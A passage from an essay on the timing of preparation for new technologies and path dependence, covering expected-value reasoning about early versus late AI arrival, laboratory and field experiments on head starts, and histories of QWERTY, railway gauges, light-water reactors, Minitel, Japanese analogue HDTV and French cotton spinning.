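Greenblatt's conclusion depends heavily on his forecast and on how well work aimed at an early arrival of AI carries over to a late one. Suppose a slow project is worth 10 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. With Ord's one-in-five chance of an early arrival, its expected value is 8. To match that, a project that helps only if AI arrives early would have to be worth 40 in that case. If it were also worth 5 in the late case, 20 would be enough. With even odds, the slow project's expected value falls to 5, and the competing project needs to be worth only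 5 in each case. Someone who accepts Ord's forecast would therefore need good evidence that work has two to four times as much effect in the early case.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Taylor, reaches a more mixed conclusion. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

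MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately have the most leverage to prevent an AI takeover if AI arrives early. They think funders have more leverage if it arrives closer to 2035, because new organisations and newly trained researchers need time before they can use large sums well. For other ways of improving the future, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, they tentatively favour work that assumes AI is more than ten years away.

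Part of their reasoning is that a takeover would destroy more value if society were otherwise in good shape. They estimate that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because earlier automation makes it more likely that a few people will gain extreme power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore be worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought presents the note as rough, and nobody can check such estimates. The point about funders is easier to defend, since training and recruitment visibly take time.

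Some preparation for a late arrival also has to begin now, because a government can't give somebody twenty years' experience in the last two years before a technology arrives. In the interview, Ord suggests dividing the work so that somebody prepares for each plausible date and individuals specialise in the work that suits them. Under this division, people who can achieve something immediately should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it.

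### General capacities before specific solutions

Ord concluded in 2014 that people should usually build general resources first and leave most direct work on particular dangers until later. Poor foresight matters less for money, political influence and committed supporters because people can redirect them when they learn more.

The threshold example can be extended to show when this order makes sense. Suppose that exactly one of four equally likely forms of a technology will arrive. Preparing for any one form costs 10, and a crash programme costs 30. For 10, a government can instead train people in general skills that would halve both the cost of any crash programme and any loss that the programme could not avert. The expected total costs are:

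| Strategy | No unavoidable loss | Loss of 20 | Loss of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the crash programme | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Prepare for one form | 32.5 | 47.5 | 85 |
| Prepare for all four forms | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Train people in general skills | 25 | 35 | 60 |

General training is the cheapest strategy if the unavoidable loss is zero or 20. If the loss is 70, the government should prepare for all four forms, even though three-quarters of its spending will be unnecessary. General training and preparing for all four forms cost the same when the loss is 30. The case for general training also depends on how well it carries over to whatever form arrives. If it reduced the cost of a crash programme by only a quarter, the total cost with no unavoidable loss would be 32.5, and the government would do better to wait.

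Research into which form is coming can be even more valuable. If the government could identify the form in time for ordinary preparation, it would need to spend only 10 on preparing. Even with no unavoidable loss, it could pay up to 15 for that research and do no worse than with general training.

Ord also allows for some specific research at the start, because it may show whether a danger is real or give a new field enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers. For the government with the thirty-year forecast, the best early investments are therefore likely to be skills that every version of the technology will require and research into which version is coming. It should also start early on solutions for a particular version if the work can't be sped up later, or if a delay would do damage that no crash programme could repair.

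## Laboratory and field experiments on head starts

Arthur assumed in his model that every buyer chooses a technology once it has got far enough ahead. Experiments can test whether real people do the same when researchers choose which option gets the head start.

### Sixty markets that left the worse platform

For *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran a laboratory experiment on lock-in. Subjects chose between two platforms, places where two groups of people meet to do business, such as auction sites. According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, 80 people took part in groups of four. Each market lasted 15 rounds. Only one platform was open for the first five rounds, and in most markets it was the worse one. The other platform then opened, and subjects chose between the two in each of the last ten rounds.

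Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, compare the game to two buyers and two sellers choosing which of two islands to trade on. Sellers want to be where the buyers are, preferably without the other seller, and buyers want the reverse. In one version of the game, each player earned the following points per round, after paying a fee to use the platform:

| Who is on the player's platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
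|---|---|---|
| All four players | 9 | 7 |
| The player alone | 1 | 1 |
| The player and both people from the other side, without the competitor | 10 | 8 |

All four players gain if they move to the better platform together, but a player who moves alone earns 1 point instead of 7.

Hossain and Morgan report, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, that none of their sixty markets got stuck on the worse platform. When the better platform opened second and charged a higher fee, it reached 90 per cent of the market in four rounds and kept that share. When the better platform opened first, the worse one attracted some players for two rounds and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

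The payoffs help explain this result. A player who moves as soon as the better platform opens loses 6 points in that round if nobody joins her. If the others follow in the next round, she gains 2 points in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 18 in total. Moving is therefore worthwhile if she thinks the chance that they will follow is greater than one in three. She probably won't be alone even in the first round, since 60 to 65 per cent of players chose the better platform at the first opportunity when Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment.

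### How one payoff changed the result

Heggedal and Helland first ran the original game with 48 Norwegian students. Each student played in three markets, and by the third, the better platform received more than 90 per cent of choices.

They then changed a single payoff for another 60 students, raising the 8 points in the bottom row of the version shown above to 19. A seller who stays on the worse platform earns this amount if the other seller has left and both buyers are still there. In standard theory, the change should make no difference. The remaining seller would have stayed anyway, because 8 points is already more than the 1 he would get by leaving. Nobody receives the higher payoff once all four players are on the same platform.

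In practice, the change made players much worse at coordinating. Where the worse platform had the head start, the better platform's average share in the third market fell from 93 to about 24 per cent. The four players in each of those five markets never all chose the better platform in the same round.

When one seller moves, the other earns more than twice what he would get if everyone moved, which rewards being slow to leave. Heggedal and Helland found that players tended to repeat choices that had paid well, so a seller who had once earned 19 points by staying was likely to stay again. The last garage in town that repairs petrol cars might benefit in the same way after its competitors switch to electric cars, as long as enough people still drive petrol ones. *Do traders learn to select efficient market institutions?* describes a similar temptation in another experiment, where some sellers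 accepted a shrinking number of customers in return for higher profits. When returns to scale were constant, both markets stayed open.

Another possible explanation is that the higher payoff made the worse platform a safer choice for players who were unsure what the others would do. Heggedal and Helland tested this with two versions of the game. By a standard measure, the higher payoff made the worse platform safer in only one version, but coordination failed in both.

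Hossain and Morgan's finding therefore holds only for some payoffs. Whether a group leaves a worse platform can depend on what people earn during the move, even if nobody would earn that amount once the move was over. But Heggedal and Helland didn't produce lock-in either. With the higher payoff, 27 per cent of players changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4 per cent in the original game, and the groups never settled on the worse platform.

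Unlike Hossain and Morgan, they also found that the head start had a small lasting effect. Starting on the worse platform made a player less likely to choose the better one later, by 9 percentage points in the original game and 11 in the altered one. Most of the lead faded, but some of it remained in the last few rounds. The evidence for this remaining effect is weaker in the original game.

### When moving is final or expensive

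Players in these games could switch platforms for free in every round. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016) instead studied irreversible choices. Players were strongly inclined to follow once somebody had moved, as theory predicts, but they were more reluctant than predicted to go first. An old platform could therefore keep its users even if most of them would follow someone who left.

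In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey asked two players to find a compatible pair of platforms without talking to each other, and charged them for switching. Each player preferred the other to pay for the switch. When compatible platforms always worked, players switched less readily as the charge rose. When compatible platforms sometimes failed by chance, a charge made players less willing to switch at first, but a large charge deterred them no more than a small one. Neither platform was better or had a head start, so the experiment doesn't show how long a switching cost can keep people using a poor early choice.

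### Early success given at random

Outside the laboratory, successful people and projects often go on to have more success. This could be because they are better, or because one lucky success leads to another. To separate these explanations, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave early successes at random to users of four websites. The sociologist Kieran Healy describes the design and main results in *success breeds success up to a point* (2014). The last two columns below leave out the gift itself:

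| Website | Sample | Random gift | Later success without the gift | Later success with the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, for funding projects | 200 unfunded projects | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions, for product reviews | 305 unrated reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive 1% of editors | An award | Fewer awards from other editors | More awards from other editors |
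| Change.org, for petitions | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

The gift also made Kickstarter projects more likely to receive any further money. Seventy per cent of the projects with a gift received some, compared with 39 per cent of the others. The petition result is less certain. If the extra signatures had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time (p = 0.079). Researchers usually require less than 5 per cent.

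Including the gift, the average lead of a favoured Kickstarter project grew from 1 donation to about 2.4, while a favoured petition's lead grew only from 12 signatures to about 12.6.

*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, a later paper on self-reinforcing success, interprets the four experiments as showing that a gift multiplied the rate of later success by a mostly constant factor. Suppose that one project attracts two donations a week and another attracts one. The gap widens by one donation every week, but the favoured project never attracts more than twice as many as the other. Because the lead grows by a steady amount, its percentage growth, k in the first section's formula, gradually falls towards zero. The paper also cites a case with higher stakes, a European grant competition in which researchers who scored just above the cut-off later won funding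 at about twice the rate of those who scored just below it.

Larger gifts added little in another Kickstarter experiment, in which van de Rijt and his colleagues gave projects nothing, one donation worth 1 per cent of their goal, or four donations worth 4 per cent in total. Healy reports that 32 per cent of the projects with no gift attracted other donors, compared with 74 per cent of those with one donation and 87 per cent of those with four. The difference between one and four donations could be due to chance. Van de Rijt (2019) notes in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that the gifts also made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goals. The first donation may reassure people that a project is worth considering, so that further donations add little.

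### A second test with 400 petitions

The uncertain petition result led to a larger experiment, which van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) report in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*. They wrote 400 similar petitions about economic inequality in the American states and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures from volunteers who supported it. Some visitors signed petition after petition, including one who signed 321 of them, so the researchers also counted people who had signed only one:

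| Initial signatures | Average later signatures, all signers | Average later signatures, people who signed only one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

The effect rises steadily and is statistically significant (p = 0.026) only when repeat signers are excluded. Even then it is tiny, since a petition needed about 150 initial signatures to gain one more. A lead of 54 signatures therefore lasted but barely grew, to about 54.3.

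The experiment probably understates how much popularity helps a real petition. Change.org displays its most popular petitions on its home page, where more people see them, but none of the 400 had enough signatures to qualify. The volunteers were also strangers to the visitors, who might have paid more attention to friends.

### Songs with false popularity

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested whether popularity can create hits. Across two experiments, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to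 the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of placing them at random in a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but for the rest almost any result was possible.

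Van de Rijt's later analysis of the downloads suggests that lucky early leads were fading. He divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each half with the ranking by measured quality. The correlation with the quality ranking, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely, rose from the earlier half to the later one in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment it rose from an average of 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 expected if people had chosen by quality alone. In the second it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75. Van de Rijt considers the recovery close to complete in both experiments, but these averages suggest that it was less complete in the second, where the website listed popular songs first.

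In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) gave the worst songs a much larger advantage in an experiment with 12,207 participants. In two worlds, they let visitors download songs for a while and then reversed the rankings, so that the most popular song swapped its place and download count with the least popular, the second with the second-last, and so on. This put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs. Van de Rijt found that the false lead shrank in all 20. Although the best song had fallen to the bottom of a long list, later visitors to one world downloaded it 99 times, compared with 58 for the song that had replaced it. In the other world, the counts were 75 and 74. The experiment ended while the better songs were still gaining, so nobody knows whether all of them would have recovered their places.

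### When a false lead can last

Van de Rijt argues that a worse option keeps its lead only if the share of people now choosing it is at least as large as its share of past choices. A similar condition decides whether one colour takes over in the urn models described earlier. Suppose that only 15 per cent of people would prefer option A on their own, but 95 per cent of the first group chose it. Suppose also that popularity influences everyone after that, so that the share of each new group choosing A is halfway between 15 per cent and A's share of all past choices. Then 55 per cent of the second group will choose A. If the groups are the same size, A's share of all choices falls to 75 per cent, and only 45 per cent of the third group will choose it. If later groups follow the same pattern, A will eventually lose its lead.

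People may resist a misleading crowd even when following it would be rational. In an experiment by Goeree and colleagues, subjects drew a coloured ball, saw other people's earlier guesses and then guessed which of two urns the ball had come from. By van de Rijt's calculation, when about 90 per cent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 per cent of subjects also guessed wrong. When 64 per cent of earlier guesses were wrong, 57 per cent of subjects guessed wrong, so in both cases subjects made mistakes less often than the people before them.

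Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to see how the process would end. More than 5,000 people chose between pairs of options such as wallpapers, pieces of music and imaginary election candidates. He started each pair with a false tally that gave the worse option about 93 per cent of the choices. Roughly half of the first hundred people chose the worse option, but the better option eventually won in all seven pairs. Over the whole experiment, the worse options received an average of 39 per cent of choices, compared with 37 per cent among people who saw no tally.

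He got a different result when he let people choose only from the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the computer entered it automatically. In this version, the worse option became locked in for two of the seven pairs. Something similar could happen in a town whose shops stock only the best-selling product, because customers who would prefer another never see it.

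None of these experiments tests the mechanism in Arthur's model, because a song doesn't improve when more people download it. Van de Rijt accepts that technologies with increasing returns may become locked in. His results count against a different explanation, that people become trapped simply because they copy one another.

### Stakes, time and sunk capital

The players in the platform games risked very little. Heggedal and Helland paid 0.6 Norwegian kroner per point, so a player who lost 6 points by moving alone gave up 3.60 kroner, while average earnings were 196 kroner. She could also move back in the next round. A railway company that changes its gauge alone cannot reverse the change so cheaply.

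The experiments were also short. The Norwegian students finished in about 75 minutes, and the researchers followed the first group of petitions for two weeks and the Wikipedia editors for a month. A lead that disappears after four rounds in the laboratory could last for decades if each round lasted as long as a power station. The worse technology would still lose eventually, but a generation might have to use it in the meantime.

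The experiments leave out most of Paul David's three conditions for lasting lock-in. The platform games include one, the benefit of using the same system as other people, but not equipment that has to fit together or investments that are hard to reverse. The song experiments include none, so it is not surprising that most of the false leads faded. Still, the platform results suggest that the benefit of joining others is not enough to trap people, at least in groups of four who can move freely. Thousands of users in a market might find it harder to move together.

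In all these experiments, the head start was in users or early success, not in skills or knowledge. They therefore cannot show whether a country that trains its engineers early will keep its advantage. A fair test would have to last long enough for rival countries to train engineers too.

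## Histories of technical standards and national programmes

Histories cover the long periods, interdependent equipment and slowly learned skills that the experiments left out. Among these histories, economists have argued most about the typewriter keyboard, whose layout has hardly changed in about 150 years.

### How QWERTY became the standard

In 1867 Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter. Each key swung a metal typebar up to the paper from below, so the typist could not see what it printed. The typebars tended to jam when she typed quickly. Sholes had started with an alphabetical keyboard, and he spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics made the last important changes to the layout now called QWERTY.

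QWERTY's early lead was small. David (1985) estimates in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival companies soon sold typewriters without typebars, which could use any layout. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row of ten letters can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly adopting QWERTY, and over the next ten years the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

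David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, in which typists memorise the positions of the keys. Touch typing spread from the late 1880s, and its first teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and new typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Few employers would pay to teach a different one, because a typist could take her skill to another company. Manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits. In this account, QWERTY's head start grew because people had prepared for only one version of the technology.

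David also believed that the industry had chosen the wrong keyboard. He cited a wartime US Navy experiment with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to the Navy, when typists switched to it, the gain in speed covered the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

### The evidence for Dvorak's keyboard

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors*, a version of their argument published in the magazine *Reason*, describes the flaws in the Navy's experiment. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard increased their speed by 75 per cent, while eighteen who took further training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the Navy's report calculated the Dvorak group's gain by comparing the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the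 average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of the early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. They also report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had conducted the experiment himself as a naval officer.

Later tests were much less favourable to his keyboard:

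| Test | Result for typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard |
|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 75% faster after 83 hours |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | More than 100 hours to regain their old speed |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 2.6% faster after 104 hours |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours |

The 1956 test is the most useful because it had a proper comparison group. Ten government typists trained on the new keyboard until they regained their old speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. The government announced the experiment in January 1956 and decided only a few months later to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023).

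With ten people in each group, the test could easily have missed a small difference. It also measured the benefit of switching keyboards, not of learning a better one from the beginning. Estimates of that benefit vary. Puffert reports that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman put it at about 10 per cent.

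Suppose the true speed advantage is 5 per cent. A beginner would gain it without extra training if both keyboards were equally common. An experienced typist who spent 100 hours retraining would need about 2,000 hours of typing to make up the time, or more than five years at an hour a day. This estimate is too low, because 100 hours of extra practice on QWERTY would also have made her faster. An early choice can therefore be slightly worse for every new user and still not be worth reversing for existing users.

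### Why the layout suited Sholes's machine

David treated QWERTY's success as partly a historical accident, but the layout solved a real problem. The typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring ones were especially likely to jam if the typist used them in quick succession. Sholes had too few typebars for numbers and punctuation to separate all the letters, so some letters had to be neighbours. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that Sholes chose neighbours that rarely occur together in English, such as F and V. Kay tested this by counting how often *A Tale of Two Cities* would require a typist to use two neighbouring typebars in a row on a Remington of 1896:

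| Layout | Risky letter pairs in the novel | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | One every 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | One every 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | One every 14 words |

On that machine, Dvorak's keyboard would have been a poor choice. Kay also found that the French, German and Italian versions of QWERTY avoided placing the letters of common pairs in those languages next to each other. Spanish typists, however, used the English arrangement, which suited their language poorly because it put A next to Z, a pair that came up 1,330 times in a single Spanish novel. Kay suggests that manufacturers may not have thought the Spanish-speaking market worth a separate design. The English layout spread there because American companies dominated exports.

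QWERTY lost its advantage over other layouts from about 1900, when typewriters that printed where the typist could see the page replaced the older design and the position of the typebars under the paper no longer mattered. People kept using QWERTY even so. Kay's results can therefore support either side, depending on whether the question is why Sholes chose the layout or why people still use it. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) had earlier concluded from similar text searches that the evidence strongly supported David and Arthur on path dependence.

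*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that QWERTY is not a case of path dependence at all. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 letters and other documents from Sholes and his business partner, James Densmore, and found only a few minor references to the keyboard's design. They infer that the partners were protecting a trade secret. However, the partners may have thought the keyboard unimportant, and Galbraith and Kay themselves describe it as one technical fix among many. *On the Prehistory of QWERTY* (Yasuoka and Yasuoka, 2010) gives a different origin, in which the keyboard came from a printing telegraph and developed to suit people receiving Morse code. It agrees with Kay that nobody designed the keyboard to slow typists down.

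Galbraith and Kay's other main argument is that computer users can now change their layout with free software, but hardly any do. The software means that equipment no longer holds them back, but it does not remove the effort of learning a new layout or the inconvenience of finding QWERTY on every other computer. Galbraith and Kay also report that QWERTY makes better use of alternating hands than Dvorak's layout does, but they compared only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common three-letter groups.

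A letter that Densmore typed in November 1872 shows how easily a typist could once switch keyboard layouts. He was using a new arrangement of keys for only the second time, and by the end of the letter he was "beginning to get quite familiar with it". Government typists in 1956 needed more than 100 hours to switch. Over the same period it became easier to change the machines, and by the 1930s resoldering one for a new layout cost only $5. The remaining difficulty was retraining the typists.

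There is now little reason to believe the Navy's results, or that typists lose more than a few per cent by using QWERTY. It is less clear why the layout won in the 1890s. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that rival keyboards had a fair chance, since typists using the Caligraph, which had a different layout, claimed speed records in 1889, and that manufacturers could have trained typists on their own machines. Puffert replies that they have not shown that manufacturers did this in the years when QWERTY became dominant, whereas David showed that independent schools were teaching QWERTY. If David is right about the schools, an early lead in trained typists decided the outcome, although QWERTY was also quite a good keyboard.

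### Railway gauge and the southern conversion

The standard railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is 4 feet 8½ inches. It came from a group of coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. He used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for railways abroad. Puffert notes that a rival team competing for the contract wanted 5 feet 6 inches. Most engineers have since preferred a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but they don't think the improvement would be worth the cost of converting.

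Differences between railway gauges caused more trouble than the choice of any particular gauge. Early builders planned for local traffic and did not expect their lines to join a national network. In the late 1830s some chose broad gauges to make room for more powerful locomotives, although improvements in locomotive design soon removed most of the advantage. From the 1860s others chose narrow gauges, which allowed sharper curves in mountains. Builders gave each new line the same gauge as the lines it connected with, so areas with a common gauge grew until they met areas with another. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in widespread use.

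Most railways in the American South had a gauge of 5 feet. At the edge of the region, workers had to move freight between trains or change the wheels under the cars. A railway that converted to the northern gauge alone would have gained easy access to the North but lost easy access to its southern neighbours. As trade between the regions grew, access to the North became more valuable. One large line converted in 1881 and another in 1885, which put pressure on their competitors.

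The remaining companies converted together over about two days, beginning on 31 May 1886. They already belonged to an association that set freight rates, so they were used to negotiating with each other. Their representatives met in Atlanta that February to agree on a date and a method. Workers drove new spikes in advance, and then thousands of men moved one rail inwards by three inches on more than 11,000 miles of track. The companies chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the standard gauge for trains to run on both. The main expenses were labour and altering the wheels of locomotives and cars. Because the new gauge was narrower, the companies could reuse the rails and sleepers and did not have to widen any tunnels or bridges.

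The southern companies gave up their gauge after about fifty years without government compulsion, although their network met all three conditions that David thought produced lasting lock-in. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own broad gauge until 1892, and Australia still has three gauges. Puffert finds that costly differences survived where each network had grown large before anyone saw the value of joining them. Where railways agreed on a single gauge, it was always one of the earliest. The southern companies, for example, replaced their own early gauge with one within half an inch of Stephenson's.

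Britain's coal wagons were hard to replace. They were small and had outdated brakes, and the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them in 1915. Many belonged to the collieries, and the law required railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. A railway that bought modern wagons would also have saved little until most of the old ones had gone. Puffert reports Scott's estimate that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent a year. The historian Van Vleck defended the small wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries. The wagons lasted until the state took over the railways and collieries after the Second World War.

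The survival of these wagons may be a rare example of third-degree path dependence, the avoidable kind that Liebowitz and Margolis doubt exists. Puffert is cautious because Scott did not estimate what changing the law earlier would have cost. Either way, the owners' legal rights did as much to keep the wagons in use as the equipment did. By contrast, the southern American railways owned their track and could agree among themselves to change it.

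### Light-water reactors

The US Navy needed a compact reactor for its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, and chose a design that used ordinary water under pressure, known as a light-water reactor. The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a reactor that the Navy's team had adapted from a design for an aircraft carrier. Manufacturers therefore had years of experience with light-water designs before most electricity companies ordered their first reactor.

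Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the American lead in light-water reactors grew through learning. The histories of other countries partly fit his argument. Britain and France both began with reactors that used graphite and gas. France switched to light water around 1970, and Britain eventually built a light-water station too. But Canada kept its heavy-water design and exported it, so the American lead did not eliminate every rival. Most of the world's nuclear power stations now use light-water reactors, and the lock-in, if it is one, has not ended.

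Fuel factories, safety rules and operator training are all designed for light-water reactors, so switching to another design would mean changing them too. A power station may also run for forty years or longer. The first company to order a different design would have to pay for much of this development itself, while later buyers would share the benefit.

Cowan saw scientific and engineering reasons to think that the world may have passed over a better reactor, but whether it did is unclear. Several countries built large reactors cooled by gas or liquid sodium, and some performed badly. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado and Superphénix in France both closed early after long interruptions. These failures are weaker evidence against the alternatives than they seem, because engineers were comparing a few early models with a design they had been improving for decades. As in Cowan's model of technologies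 with unknown quality, a few disappointing trials may have ended the search too early.

France's change of reactor design also shows how preparation can outlast a commitment to one design. The country gave up its own type of reactor but kept its nuclear engineers, research institute and state electricity company. It then built more than fifty light-water reactors.

### Minitel

In the early 1980s the French telephone administration began giving its customers Minitel, a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that worked over an ordinary telephone line. Officials expected it to replace the printed telephone directory. People could also use it to book train tickets, check their bank accounts and exchange messages, almost ten years before the World Wide Web opened to the public. Users paid by the minute on their telephone bills, and the administration passed part of the money to the businesses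 providing the services. By the end of the decade, millions of homes and offices had a terminal.

Minitel gave France a large online market before other countries had one, but it also committed France to a national system whose terminals displayed text and simple graphics and could not run new programs. When the web arrived in the 1990s, switching to it was expensive. Households had to replace a free terminal with a computer, and businesses had to give up a reliable income from telephone bills for websites that few people would pay to use. The telephone company closed Minitel in 2012, after thirty years.

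In 1997 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel could hold back newer uses of information technology. Three years later a smaller share of people used the internet in France than in Germany or Britain, which seems to support him, although the share was about as low in Spain, which had no online system of comparable size. French households also owned relatively few computers. Minitel may have been one reason, since it did many of the things people elsewhere bought a computer to do, but income and prices mattered too.

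If Minitel did delay internet adoption in France, the delay was temporary. By 2010 France had closed most of the gap with Germany and Britain. Some of what people had learned from Minitel also remained useful. Xavier Niel, who made his first fortune from Minitel services, later founded Free, which became one of France's main internet providers and helped lower broadband prices. The evidence is consistent with a delay of a few years, but it cannot separate Minitel's effect from other differences between France and its neighbours.

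### Japan's analogue high-definition television

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began research on high-definition television in 1964. Its engineers developed cameras, screens and recorders for a system called Hi-Vision, and a method called MUSE for fitting the large analogue signal into a satellite channel. In 1986 Japan proposed its production standard as a worldwide standard. European governments rejected it, partly to protect their own manufacturers, and supported a rival analogue system. Japan went ahead at home and had daily satellite broadcasts by 1991.

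In 1990 the American company General Instrument threatened Japan's lead in high-definition television by announcing an all-digital system that could fit the pictures into an ordinary television channel. Europe gave up its analogue system in 1993. The United States, which had not yet committed to a standard, chose digital technology and began broadcasting in 1998. Japanese companies therefore lost the chance to sell their broadcasting system abroad, and viewers in Japan had bought expensive receivers for a standard that no other country would use.

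Japan struggled to abandon analogue high-definition television. In 1994 a senior official at the telecommunications ministry suggested doing so, but he withdrew the remark the next day after manufacturers protested. Digital high-definition broadcasts by satellite began in December 2000, but NHK continued the analogue service for its existing viewers until 2007.

These dates are only weak evidence that the early programme delayed digital television. Japan started digital high-definition broadcasts two years after the United States, but Japanese viewers could already watch high-definition programmes before 1998. Most Europeans had to wait until the mid-2000s. A country with no analogue programme might have moved to digital sooner, or it might have had little reason to hurry.

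The broadcasting method became obsolete, but Japanese companies could still use what they had learned about cameras, screens and recorders, because digital television needed those as well. The digital format with 1,080 visible lines has 1,125 lines in total, the number NHK had chosen for Hi-Vision. In the terms of the first section, much of Japan's preparation kept its value even though its commitment to MUSE had failed.

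### What case histories leave out

Historians study these technologies because something about them lasted, or because a well-known programme failed. They have less reason to write about a standard that people dropped without difficulty. Liebowitz and Margolis mention one such standard, the operating system CP/M, which gave way to DOS and then Windows. A collection of famous cases therefore can't show what share of early choices become locked in. That share also depends on what the historian counts as a case. A historian who treats the North American railway gauge as one case finds an early choice that still survives, but one who treats each of the six main gauges of the 1870s as a separate case would find that most of them disappeared as standards.

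The other difficulty is that nobody has seen the rejected alternative develop. Kay could test Dvorak's layout on an old Remington because the result depends only on the letters in a text and the positions of the typebars. No such calculation can show how a gas-cooled reactor would perform after fifty years of improvement, or what French companies would have built if the telephone administration had not given away terminals. Comparing countries helps, as with Canada's reactors and Spain's use of the internet, but France and Spain already differed in many ways before Minitel, and France chose its programme for reasons connected with its telephone industry.

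## Regions and countries that adopted technologies early

Most comparisons of early and late adopters have the same weakness as the Minitel comparison between France and Spain. The first towns to install electricity, for example, may have been richer and better educated than their neighbours, and might have prospered without it. A natural experiment avoids this problem because an outside event or an accident of geography determines which places adopt early. Suppose towns near waterfalls started out no richer than other towns but could generate electricity cheaply, which made them 30 percentage points more likely to adopt it early. If they are 3 per cent richer on average fifty years later, early adoption raised incomes by about 10 per cent (3 ÷ 0.3) in the towns that adopted because of the waterfall. Economists call the waterfall an instrument. The calculation is valid only if waterfalls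 affect incomes through electricity alone. If they also attract tourists, the 10 per cent includes the effect of tourism.

### Cotton spinning behind the Napoleonic blockade

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses the Napoleonic Wars in this way. France was then far behind Britain in mechanised cotton spinning. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies, which spin several threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, so French spinners could get drawings of the machines more easily than experience of running them. Their yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn in London.

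In 1806 Napoleon closed the Continent's ports to British goods. His troops enforced the ban well along the French coast, but British traders smuggled cotton in by other routes. In the south they had secure bases at Gibraltar and Malta. Their northern routes, through Sweden and the island of Heligoland, often closed. Yarn that had once crossed the Channel now reached northern France by a long detour, while the routes to southern France changed much less. For northern spinners, the detour worked like an unintended tariff on British yarn.

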